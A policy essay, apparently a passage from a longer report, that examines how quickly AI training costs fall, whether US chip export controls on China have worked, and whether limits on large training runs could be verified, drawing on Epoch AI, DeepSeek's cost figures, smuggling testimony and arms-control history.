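The last two costs show how quickly a small error in the rate grows over three years, but they are not believable as forecasts. Anyone who gives a date by which hobbyists will be able to train today's best model is mostly guessing. The lag is much less sensitive to the rate, and the middle estimate of seven months matches Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The match is partly luck, because the real companies do not all have a tenth of the leaders' compute or use equally good methods.

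A short lag can also make a rival seem to be catching up when it isn't. When the frontier moves faster, the same tenfold disadvantage in compute amounts to fewer months. In the table, a rival seven months behind has the same share of the leaders' compute as one a year behind.

### Measuring progress in methods

The usual source for the eight-month halving time is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's score at predicting text from Wikipedia or from an older standard collection called the Penn Treebank. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

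L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model gets, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make each parameter and piece of data count for more every year, and looked for the rate of improvement that best fitted the scores. They found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly five to 14 months. They also found that extra compute improved performance more than better methods did over the period.

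The calculation treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled, which Ho now calls clearly false. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the equation could wrongly attribute some gains to the passage of time. Ho accepts a critic's argument that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the calculated rate.

Other researchers get much higher figures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls 60-fold each year, halving about every two months. It looks at models that reached a level with less compute than any earlier model, fits a line through these record-holders at each level, and combines the slopes. This figure is more relevant to a follower, who can copy the most efficient developer rather than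 the average one.

Few models have reached any particular capability level, so one pair can distort the trend line for the training compute needed to reach it. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall 244-million-fold. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, can also make progress look faster than it is, because researchers usually count the compute used to train the small model but not the compute a rival developer used to train the large one.

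Ho's simplest check compares two OpenAI models. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a two- to fivefold improvement each year. All this evidence supports a several-fold yearly fall in training costs, but it doesn't justify a much more precise estimate.

Running a model at a given level of performance is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Competition and cheaper hardware account for some of this. Looking only at open models and adjusting for falling hardware prices, the study estimates that better algorithms account for about a threefold drop each year. People who download a model's weights get this benefit without having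 to train a model themselves.

### Do small developers get the same gains?

The formula assumes that a better method saves everyone the same proportion of their compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that large developers have gained far more than small ones. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most made less than a twofold difference. The tested changes included the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, which most current language models use. Together they gave a 7.9-fold saving, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7-fold.

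Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated these trends to the scale of 2023's models, the total compute saving since 2012 came to about 3,360-fold. Most of it came from two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. But for a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ operations, better algorithms had saved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that a decade of Moore's law would give.

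Some methods for cutting training costs work best at large scale, which weakens the claim that costs will keep falling until anyone can train a dangerous model. These methods can initially make a capability that first appears in a huge training run much cheaper. As the run shrinks, each further improvement of this kind saves less. The cost could therefore fall quickly to what a medium-sized company can afford, but much more slowly to what a hobbyist can afford.

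A decade of efficiency gains measured against old designs is weak evidence that today's capabilities will get cheaper at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that builds the same type of Transformer every year, only bigger. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, an older design, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer of the same size.

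But the experiments were small. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the results for large models are extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the measurements. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes to the models but took their figures for better training data from other studies. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements to the models since GPT-2 with improvements to the training text. On a simple reading of their result, data accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. GPT-2's training text consisted roughly of pages linked from popular Reddit posts, while newer collections draw on the whole web and use trained filters to select the most useful pages.

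If better data is the main reason for the savings, small developers may do better than Gundlach and colleagues suggest. Anyone can download the best open datasets, and filtering data well helps even on a small budget. Ho thinks data and scale both matter, but neither fully explains the speed of progress. Until someone repeats the experiments with much larger models, it is hard to know where the fall in costs will slow down.

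### The bill at the frontier

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the main source for the 2.4-fold annual growth in budgets. The paper covers 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it came out. Each model's estimated cost is the value that the chips and other hardware lost during the final training run, plus electricity. The 90 per cent interval for the annual growth in this cost is 2.0-fold to 2.9-fold. GPT-4 was the most expensive model, at $40 million.

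That figure is only a small part of what a newcomer would need to spend. Cottier and colleagues counted only a fraction of the price of GPT-4's hardware, because OpenAI could use it again after the run, but buying all of it would have cost about $800 million. Developing a model also takes experiments and failed attempts, and they estimated that total compute is 1.2 to 4 times what the final run uses. For the four models they studied in most detail, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost, including their equity.

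Estimates of growth since then vary. Epoch AI's latest estimate is 3.5-fold a year. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch's database to show that the most expensive known run as of July 2026 cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4, which is closer to a doubling each year. Some of the difference may come from runs whose costs outsiders cannot estimate. The hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers also grew more slowly than training costs, at 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). One reason is that developers now train each model for longer on the same machine.

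A better model does not always need a bigger final training run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. But OpenAI still had to pay for the research that made this possible. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's total bill for compute and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A one-gigawatt data centre, about the size of the largest now in use, costs about $38 billion to build and equip.

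### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known evidence that frontier AI had become cheap came from DeepSeek. In December 2024, the technical report on its V3 model put the cost of training at $5.576 million. The company reached this figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The hours covered the main training run and the shorter stages that followed it. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded its earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The calculation also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips.

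It is fairer to compare this sum with the $40 million for GPT-4's final training run, 21 months earlier, than with the whole budgets of American companies. Many people made the second comparison, but those budgets include everything that DeepSeek left out. If costs halve every six months, $40 million falls to about $3.5 million over 21 months. DeepSeek based its figure on rental prices, which Cottier and colleagues found give costs about twice as high on average, so the comparable prediction is about $7 million. V3 was at least as good as the original GPT-4, and its cost was roughly what the trend predicted.

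Applying Cottier and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 4 would put DeepSeek's total compute cost for the model at about $7 million to $22 million, excluding staff costs. Even that may be too low, because Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. A company that could simply copy the leaders' methods should not need so many experiments.

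In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. On some tests it came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released only months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. A determined follower can therefore sometimes stay close to the frontier with far less compute.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) uses DeepSeek to argue that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because developers can substitute better algorithms and synthetic data for hardware. This is true for reaching a fixed level of capability. At the frontier, however, the leaders can apply the same improvements to far more chips, so a follower narrows the gap only if an improvement helps it more than it helps them.

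### Can ingenuity make up for less compute?

Ho considers how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might make up the difference. It could invent better methods, but testing new ideas also takes compute, and OpenAI and Google made several of the biggest advances. It could also copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But the leaders also learn from the follower, especially when it publishes its models, and by the time it has finished a new training run they have moved on again.

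The most promising way to narrow the compute gap is distillation, which lets a follower benefit from a model that somebody else paid to develop. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute. Ho expects that, for a broad set of capabilities, distillation will narrow a tenfold compute gap several-fold but not close it. In the illustrative case above, narrowing the gap from tenfold to threefold would cut the lag from a year to about six months.

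Distillation works less well when the new model is much smaller. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several smaller models. On a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. The smallest still scored 83.9 per cent on a mathematics test, so a much smaller model can be enough for a user, including a criminal, who needs only one narrow skill.

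The leaders can lengthen the lag by keeping their best models and methods to themselves. They can also use those models to speed up their own research, and Ho expects this speedup to become much more important within a few years. If it does, a rival could fall further behind even with the same share of the world's compute.

### Who meets the danger first?

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling costs. Under the access effect, more people can afford a given level of performance. Under the performance effect, everyone gets better performance for the same money, including the biggest spenders. Suppose a large AI company, a smaller firm and a single researcher all want to train a model that finds serious flaws in software, and none of them can yet. As efficiency improves, the large company gets there first, then the firm, then the researcher. By the time the researcher can train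 such a model, the large company has a much better one.

The leading companies should therefore usually encounter new dangers first, so governments have only a few companies to watch. These companies can test their models, warn others and help build defences. This answers an important concern of the pessimists, because falling costs alone do not let a poorly funded actor surprise the world with the most advanced capability. But falling costs do eventually give such actors capabilities that were dangerous when the leaders first reached them.

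A head start is most useful when the defender can use a better model to undo the attacker's advantage. A leading company can use its newest model to look for flaws in common software, which helps if its maintainers fix them before weaker models can find them. In some contests, being slightly better than an opponent is enough to win, so the leaders' advantage can remain valuable even as everyone improves.

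A better model is much less useful to defenders when attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that can predict how proteins behave. It might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had helped to design. Early warning would still help, but the better model would not remove the threat.

Performance can also reach a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times as much compute as a student can hardly build a better one. If a model can already guide someone through making a weapon, further progress by the leading developers does not make that model less dangerous, and the number of people who have it keeps rising.

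Some dangers may appear first in cheaper models. Training an early version of AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and similar specialised tools might help someone design a pathogen. A government that watched only the biggest training runs could miss such tools. Leading developers might also fail to recognise a dangerous capability in their own model before releasing it, and would then learn of it at the same time as everyone else.

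Open release shortens the head start the most, because nobody else then has to pay for the training. Open-weight models have recently been four months behind the frontier, which is far less than the time it takes for a $100 million training run to become affordable to a small group. Most people who might misuse a model would therefore first get access when someone with a large budget releases one openly.

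## Can control of chips do for AI what control of uranium did for the bomb?

Advanced chips are the best evidence against the pessimists' assumption that AI has no input that can be withheld. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, they are physical objects that use a lot of power, and very few companies can make them. The United States has been trying to keep them from China since October 2022. Chinese developers are short of compute at least partly as a result, but their models are only months behind, and large numbers of banned chips have reached China anyway.

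### A short supply chain

The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them with machines that print circuit patterns in extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds those machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of the market for designing such chips at over 90 per cent, and TSMC's share of contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips at about 90 per cent in 2020. These shares may have changed since, but ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor to ASML cannot appear quickly.

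American export rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US government can restrict what TSMC makes for Chinese customers.

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models because it has four properties:

- **Detectability.** A large training run needs thousands of chips in a building with heavy cooling and its own power supply.
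- **Excludability.** A chip can do only so much work at a time, and whoever holds it can disconnect a user. Nobody can do that to people who have downloaded a paper or a dataset.
- **Quantifiability.** An official can count chips and look up how many operations a second each one performs.
- **Concentration of supply.** A government that wants to control chips has to deal with only a few companies.

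*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives a good example of the first and third properties. It uses commercial satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to work out, from the cooling units on and around four buildings, that the computers inside could draw about 286 megawatts. It then estimates from Huawei's chip sales that the chips already running there equalled about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a common unit. The 90 per cent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so outsiders can find a big data centre much more easily than they can measure its computing power. Satellite images also don't show what the chips are calculating, which is a separate problem for anyone who wants to monitor training runs.

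### The uranium comparison

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium, because both are slow, expensive and possible to monitor. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, since it processes the data that passes through it. Chips are easier to control than nuclear goods by one measure, the number of suppliers. Between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear exporters' control list, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one.

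The best-known plan of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of an AI data company. It proposes that governments keep track of every high-end chip, as they try to with fissile material, by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building features into chips that report their location. Governments would also protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft, and AI companies would screen for malicious use, as DNA suppliers check orders for known pathogens.

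The plan is meant to keep AI from terrorists and small pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. The plan's limited aim makes the chip controls more politically plausible, because Washington and Beijing both have reasons to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, just as Washington and Moscow both opposed the spread of the bomb. But chip controls are worst at stopping terrorists, who do not need to train a frontier model if they can download one and run it on a few chips.

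Sastry and colleagues accept this point and see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights. They also suggest that, because efficiency keeps improving, compute controls may delay people's access to a capability rather than prevent it. Small specialised models, including some with military uses, may need too little compute for the controls to affect them.

AI chips are also ordinary commercial goods, and most of Nvidia's go to companies for everyday business. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Nvidia's 2026 production at roughly six million AI chips. Chips are not radioactive, so a port cannot screen for them as it can for uranium. No inspection agency could track six million new chips a year as closely as the IAEA tracks plutonium.

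Control of chips may not need to be as strict as control of uranium. Eight kilograms of missing plutonium could be enough for a bomb, but even eight hundred missing chips are far too few to train a frontier model. Stolen chips, unlike stolen weights, cannot be copied, and they lose much of their value within a few years as better ones come out. Chip controls can therefore work even if a good many chips get past them. It is harder to say whether too many have got past the American controls.

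### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rules stopped Nvidia from selling China its best chips and restricted the equipment for making advanced ones. Nvidia responded with versions that stayed just inside the limits, including the H800, which has slower connections between chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023 the US government tightened the limits to cover the H800, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20.

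Policy then became much less steady. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20, which halted sales, but it relented in July. In August it agreed to grant the licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. That December the president said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. The pessimists are right that export policy gives way to commercial interests, since the government was proposing to take a share of the revenue from chips it had treated as a threat to national security.

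Controls on other countries changed just as much. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which covered model weights, would also have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For those eighteen months, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied.

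The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is much tougher. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent time on one in another country. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is roughly the compute of 750 H100s, far below what a frontier training run needs. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though not for most sales to American companies there.

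*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), an announcement from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing restrictions. It also repeats that the United States wants the rest of the world to adopt American technology. Those aims conflict whenever a Malaysian data centre has Chinese customers. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Losses on that scale will create pressure for exemptions.

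### "Regretfully, I do believe"

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." For years the company had said that nobody was smuggling its most advanced chips into China.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Nvidia later discovered that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang said Nvidia had followed the export rules but could not control where its products went after a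 sale.

That defence may be sincere, but it suggests a serious weakness in the controls, which rely on a company to check its customers even though it earns more if it asks fewer questions. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes how Huang spent years cultivating officials in Washington, Taipei and Beijing so that Nvidia could keep selling to China. A nuclear exporter has similar temptations, but it has few customers, and IAEA inspectors visit them.

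Senators of both parties wanted stricter enforcement. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put profit ahead of national security. The committee also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The Commerce Department has relaxed the policy before, but the hearing may well push it towards stricter enforcement.

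SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. The estimate comes from one firm and the conversion is crude, but even half that number would be enough for several frontier training clusters, although the chips are presumably spread among many owners.

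### Huawei's chips

Controls also give a rival a reason to build its own chips. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Nvidia's share of the market fell to 34 per cent and Huawei's reached 28 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), which cites the market researcher IDC. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) links the domestic companies' growth to the Chinese government's campaign for self-reliance.

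These figures overstate how well China has replaced what it lost. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips, and Huawei's rose by at most half that number. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Somala and Bye estimate that its 2026 flagship has about a seventh of the computing performance of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the four-year-old H100. Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips this year, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Somala and Bye therefore conclude that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. Its whole output would equal about 750,000 H100s, less than what smugglers and other channels have already brought in, by a rough estimate.

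The equipment controls explain much of Huawei's difficulty. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's best machines, so it cannot fit as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. Somala and Bye do not expect Chinese-made equivalents until after 2030. Huawei is trying to compensate with larger chips, simpler number formats that allow more calculations on the same silicon, and systems that connect 8,192 chips, against 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. The larger the system, however, the harder it is for distant chips to exchange data quickly. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuitry, but not in its AI chips until 2030, about two years after Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until then.

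Chips differ greatly from encryption, where foreign products were about as good as American ones. A Chinese developer that cannot get Nvidia's best chip must use one that is a fraction as powerful and also in short supply. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) makes a similar distinction between the whole market and the most demanding work. Controls do encourage substitutes, as the pessimists say, but the substitutes have so far been slow to arrive.

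### Did the controls fail or work?

Estimates of the compute gap between the United States and China are fairly consistent. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China and leads by six to nine months in models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the compute ratio at nine to one. Huawei's Inner Mongolia site, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7 per cent of the compute of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. People who accept these figures still disagree about whether the chip controls have worked.

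| Evidence | "The controls failed" | "The controls worked" |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models are months behind | Four years of controls have gained less than a year | A much larger lag was never likely, given how fast the field moves |
| China has a seventh to a ninth of America's compute | Good methods and distillation make up for it | This shortage is what the controls were for |
| Chinese companies smuggled and rented restricted chips | A determined buyer will always find a way | Nobody smuggles what they can easily buy, and the leaks kept China close |
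| Huawei's shipments have nearly doubled | The controls created a competitor | Its chips are still about four years behind |

The lag in months is the most popular evidence of failure, and it is weak. On Epoch AI's central estimates, the leaders' effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, so a Chinese developer with a seventh of their compute and equally good methods should have a lag L of:

L = log 7 ÷ log 50 ≈ 0.50 years, or six months

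With a ninth of the compute, a country would be about seven months behind. Uncertainty about methods widens that estimate to between four months and almost a year, and a country's total compute is only a rough guide to what its best laboratory can use. But a lag of six to nine months is about what a severe shortage of chips would produce, so it does not show that the shortage makes no difference.

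China would probably have less compute than the United States even without the controls, because American companies are richer and have spent more. The shortage alone therefore doesn't prove that the controls caused it. But Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. China thus has more than 40 per cent as much capacity as the United States, but only 11 to 14 per cent as much AI compute. Some of the difference must come from older data centres not built for AI. Still, China seems to be short mainly of good chips, rather than buildings or electricity, and the controls are the obvious reason.

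Prices would be better evidence. If the controls are binding, Chinese companies should be paying much more than companies elsewhere for the same chip, or for an hour's use of one. If the premium is small, either enough chips are getting through or Chinese companies do not want many more.

The November rule also offers a test of how much access to chips matters. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the Chinese industry, argues that Chinese companies stayed close to the frontier with smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models, and that Washington and the American laboratories moved against all three in November. If access to chips kept the lag short, the lag should grow during 2027 and 2028, once the next models are due. If it does not grow even though enforcement has cut the supply, compute mattered less than supporters of the controls believe.

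A growing lag would not by itself show that chips were the cause, because restrictions on distillation are tightening at the same time. Researchers would need to know whether Chinese training runs had also become smaller. If Beijing starts holding back the best open-weight models, the ones still released will fall behind for reasons unrelated to chips, so the comparison has to include Chinese models that stay on their developers' servers.

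A frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be strong evidence for the pessimists, especially if its training did not rely on an American model's answers. It would also be strong evidence if Huawei's output grew much faster than Somala and Bye expect. But one good model would not settle the question, because a government can gather scarce chips for a single project and still not have enough for everything else.

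The effect of the controls may be easier to see in how much AI China can use than in how good its best model is. Parrack argues that with extra compute, a country can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and put more AI workers into the economy or the armed forces. Two countries could then have almost equally good models while one ran several times as many copies. If Chinese companies rationed access, charged more for the same work or turned customers away, those would be signs of a shortage that wouldn't show up in test scores.

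## Can states check that a rival is keeping to limits on AI?

The United States can restrict chip sales to China on its own, but limiting AI development in both countries would require an agreement and a way to verify it. The pessimists' last premise is that limits on AI are too hard to verify. They are probably right about limits on how armies use finished models. Their case is weaker for very large training runs, because satellites can see the buildings where these take place, although the tools for checking what happens inside are mostly prototypes.

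### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

Nearly every military technology has civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have agreed to limit some weapons and not others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two more specific properties matter.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, so a foreign intelligence service can count battleships from a distance. A vat for growing bacteria looks the same whether its purpose is military or civilian. When distinguishability is low, a state can catch cheating only by looking more closely, usually by sending inspectors inside a rival's facilities.

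Integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, determines how much inspectors learn beyond what they came to check. Suppose a treaty bans armed drones, and inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to confirm that it makes none. They also learn how many drones the country could build in a war, where to bomb the production line, and how the factory's best commercial products work. If the armed forces use the same technology in many other weapons, the visit may also expose weaknesses in those weapons.

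The argument can be put in symbols. Let m be the least inspection that would satisfy a suspicious rival, and M the most that a state can safely allow. A verifiable deal is possible only if:

m ≤ M

Low distinguishability raises m, and high integration lowers M. Either problem alone may still allow a deal, but when a technology has both, m is likely to exceed M, in which case no amount of inspection is acceptable to both sides. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the dead zone.

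### Twenty-four technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe looked at 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the Industrial Revolution. Some changed category over time, which gives 29 cases.

| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets from 1970, space technology before 1970 | Agreements, with little need for inspectors to separate military from civilian uses |
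| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, which states checked through their own intelligence or limited inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, including ones with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses (the dead zone) | 5 | Cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention |

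Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence for their argument because its verification is weak, as the secret Soviet programme showed. That is fair, but governments did sign the convention, so being in the dead zone does not always prevent a treaty, and sometimes the result is a treaty that nobody can check.

Five cases is a small sample, and the two scholars classified them using their own judgement. The most convincing evidence comes from rockets and space technology, because the same two rivals negotiated over each technology before and after it changed category.

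In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket looked different. Missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from open pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed limits on long-range missiles. Spy satellites had also improved, but in a 1971 estimate American intelligence analysts attributed their greater confidence to differences between the rockets themselves.

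### The failed ban on anti-satellite weapons

Space technology moved in the opposite direction. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials were confident that they could spot a satellite with a bomb on it. During the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses began using them for work such as shipping and surveying.

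The Carter administration started talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown. The Americans insisted the Shuttle was a civilian craft but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. The Americans also worried that the Soviets would hide weapons on ordinary satellites. The talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which people often blame for the end of arms control in that period. Two further attempts in the 1980s also failed.

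In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons because so many spacecraft could attack satellites, and that inspections thorough enough to help would reveal too much about American forces and industry. These objections fit the theory closely. The administration also had less principled reasons to object, since it was developing an anti-satellite missile, which it tested on a satellite in 1985. But unwillingness to accept inspectors cannot fully explain its opposition, because the superpowers agreed to detailed inspections of their missiles in 1987 and 1991.

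Civilian nuclear technology is also hard to distinguish from military, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. In 1967 a senior American official observed that intelligence agencies could often find another country's nuclear plants but could rarely tell what went on inside them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore depends on inspectors. Governments could accept them because nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector who sees every room of a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about the country's tanks, aircraft or factories.

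West Germany's behaviour during the treaty negotiations supports this explanation. Its officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal civilian nuclear technology, but they did not complain that inspections would put military secrets at risk. They also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, by letting it confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

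In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe argue that the idea of an "IAEA for AI" is fundamentally flawed when applied to general-purpose models. An algorithm that plans a company's deliveries can also plan an army's, and an outsider cannot tell which it is doing without access to the system. That access might expose the code, the training data and how the armed forces use them. Vaynman and Volpe expect these barriers to remain "regardless of political conditions".

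Vaynman and Volpe's data cannot support so strong a conclusion. The 2023 study covers only weapons and the platforms that carry them. It excludes components, means of production, and enabling technologies such as electricity, so it does not cover AI. Its online appendix roughly classifies 12 of the excluded technologies. It rates semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used, and no treaty limits either. But Vaynman and Volpe warn against treating such cases as evidence, because states had little interest in limiting those technologies. Their theory also describes the effect of technology when everything else is equal, so it cannot show that politics makes no difference.

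An inspector's task also depends on the rule. Under a ban on military AI, inspectors would have to tell military systems from civilian ones, and the anti-satellite talks suggest how badly that could go. A limit on the size of training runs could apply to every run, so inspectors would instead have to measure how much computing had taken place, which is easier. Inspections would still risk giving away secrets, because companies and armed forces may use the same data centre.

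*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, applies the theory to each stage of a model's life and reaches a similar view. Military and civilian uses are hard to separate at every stage. For example, a model that helps doctors with diagnoses could also help army medics choose whom to treat first. Hickey finds compute the most promising input for telling the two apart.

AI's classification could also change, as it did for rockets. Outsiders will find military AI easier to identify if armed forces build their own data centres and train their own models there, and harder if they rent the same servers as banks and hospitals.

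### Looking for large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sets out a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation, and would prohibit undeclared runs of that size. Each would get some warning of what the other was doing, and neither would have to stop developing AI. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint body would compare those records with lists of chips and ask for access if it found discrepancies.

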